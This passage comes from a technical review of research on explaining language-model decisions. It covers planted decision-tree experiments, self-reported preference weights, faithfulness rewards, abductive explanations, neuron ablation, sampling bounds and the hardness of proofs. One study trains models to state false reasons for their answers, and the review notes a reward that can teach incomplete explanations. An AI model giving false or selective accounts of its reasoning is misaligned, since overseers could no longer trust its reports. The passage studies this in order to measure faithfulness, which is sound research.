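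*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of a language model with about two billion weights to give yes-or-no answers about cases described by ten fields, such as the price and colour of a car. Each copy learned its own random decision tree with one to four levels of tests. A third of the copies also learned to state the true reasons for each answer, a third learned to state false reasons based on unrelated fields, and a third learned no explanations.

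Another language model then saw ten cases with the trained model's answers and had to predict its answers to new ones. In some conditions it also saw the trained model's explanations or the output of one tool that reads the model's internals. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Information besides the ten answers | Trained on true reasons | Trained on no reasons | Trained on false reasons |
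|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

True explanations helped more than any tool, and false ones hurt slightly. The middle column is the most informative about ordinary models, because nobody had trained those copies to explain themselves. Their explanations raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, within the margin of error. The two gradient methods helped in every column, but circuit tracing did not reliably help in any.

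Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the scores the tools gave individual fields. The gradient scores depended largely on whether the rule used a field. The scores from most other tools depended more on which field it was than on whether the rule used it.

Even the best tool, relevance patching, helped little with the deepest trees. With four levels of tests and no explanations, it gave 60.8 per cent correct, against 57.2 per cent for the ten answers alone and about 50 per cent for guessing. It was far better than the ten answers at identifying the fields in the rule, which is easier than finding the cut-off values in a tree with up to fifteen tests.

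The planted rule needs the same checks here as in smaller models. Zhong and colleagues kept only copies that followed their tree on more than 95 per cent of test cases, so a copy could still sometimes depart from it. This doesn't affect the scores for predictions, which the researchers compared with the model's actual answers, but it could affect the scores for naming the right fields, which use the planted tree. The researchers also say that each rule depends on exactly as many fields as its tree has levels, which is true only if some trees are excluded. For example, if both leaves on one side of a two-level tree give yes and both on the other side give no, only the field at the root matters.

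In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can report a rule they learned only from examples. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary people. Each person chose within a different category, such as flats or refrigerators, using five randomly weighted attributes. The training data never included the weights.

The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had used, and asked it in separate conversations to state them. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports were not guesses about what most people like. After further training on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75.

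The models had learned the planted weights imperfectly, so it was right to compare their reports with the weights they actually used. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation in those weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models inspect their own workings, and training on choices might change what a model writes about a person's tastes without any such inspection.

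Other studies do not use a planted rule. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. An AXp passes this test for every input that matches it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts an extra fact into a prompt and rewards the model for mentioning the fact if and only if it changed the decision.

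The lookup tables expose a gap in the second rule. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has either savings or a guarantor, and the prompt already mentions savings. Adding a guarantor doesn't change the decision, so the reward favours leaving the guarantor out of the explanation. Yet {savings} and {guarantor} are both AXps of the new prompt, because either alone is enough for approval. The reward therefore teaches models to report what changed the decision, which can leave out other features that would have been enough on their own.

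*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model's answer can vary from run to run, and that asking for an explanation can change the decision. The definition of an AXp assumes a single prediction to explain. A lookup table meets that assumption because it gives one output per input, but a language model may not.

### What changes with scale

A table comes with a list of features, but a large network often has no agreed list. Xing and Lagniez had this problem with networks that recognise objects from thousands of points in space. Because a single point means little to a person, they divided each object into regions and treated each region as one feature. A different division could give a different explanation of the same prediction. In a language model, the features could be words, sentences, facts or neurons, and each choice has its own AXps.

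Letting features vary independently also creates more impossible inputs as the number of features grows. Cutting a region out of an object leaves a shape that was absent from the network's training data, so the network may be responding to the damage. Xing and Lagniez fill the gap with patches from real objects, which reduces the problem, though the patches may not fit together.

The same thing can happen inside a network. In another experiment, on questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero and cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Although this made the 12 seem to carry the answer, replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either. Their activations were nearly the same for every question and rarely near zero. Setting them to zero therefore showed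 that the model needs this constant signal, but gave no evidence that the neurons held anything about a particular capital.

Researchers also have to rely on sampling when they study large networks. Létoffé and colleagues distinguish explanations derived from a logical description of the model from explanations that hold for a sample of its behaviour. Their overview presents the sample-based kind as a rigorous alternative to Anchors, but the guarantee covers only the sampled inputs. Claims about other inputs require statistics. If fixing a set of features preserves the prediction in all $n$ random trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that it does so with probability at least $0.05^{1/n}$. Establishing a probability of at least 0.95 takes 59 trials, 0.999 takes about 3,000, and no finite number of trials can establish a probability of 1.

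Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, and the search methods for tables and trees rely on this. The property can fail when a probability replaces the guarantee. Xing and Lagniez assume that it still holds for sets that keep the prediction with high probability, but the running example is a counterexample. At (1,0,1), fixing feature 2 keeps the output at 0 for three of the four matching inputs, but fixing features 2 and 3 does so for only one of two. With a threshold of 0.7, {2} passes and {2,3} fails. Their program discards every subset of a set that fails, so it can discard good explanations. It tests single regions at the start, which would have caught this case, but it has no such check for larger sets. The eight-row table shows that the assumption can fail, but not how often it fails for real objects.

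### The cost of a proof

Proving that a set is sufficient means ruling out every exception, and for neural networks this is as hard as the satisfiability problem. A network can encode any formula made of clauses over yes/no variables. For each clause, a hidden unit computes $r(1 - k)$, where $k$ is the number of conditions in the clause that the input meets. The result is 1 if the input violates the clause and 0 otherwise. A final unit applies $r$ to 1 minus the sum of these results, so it outputs 1 if the input satisfies the whole formula and 0 otherwise. For an instance with output 0, proving that the empty set is sufficient means proving that the formula has no solution.

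This is a worst case, and solvers often do better. But the audit of Anchors needed very large formulas for very small binarized networks. Xing and Lagniez (2026) still call it an open challenge to provide guarantees for deep networks that process images or shapes. Their method therefore offers no guarantee, and nuSHAP likewise used sampled rows to assess sufficiency on images.

It is easier to guarantee only that a set of features S is sufficient within a given distance of the input. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* relates this weaker guarantee to adversarial examples. S is sufficient within that distance if every adversarial example in that range changes at least one feature in S. Programs that check networks for adversarial examples can therefore also check explanations, but the explanation may fail for any input further away.

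The other way to limit the computation a proof needs is to ask a narrower question, as Yavuz did. Those 4,096 runs establish what happens, apart from small rounding errors, for every combination of two values for each of 12 neurons on one prompt, but not for other values, neurons or prompts. Each additional neuron doubles the number of runs, so a table for 30 neurons would need more than a billion.
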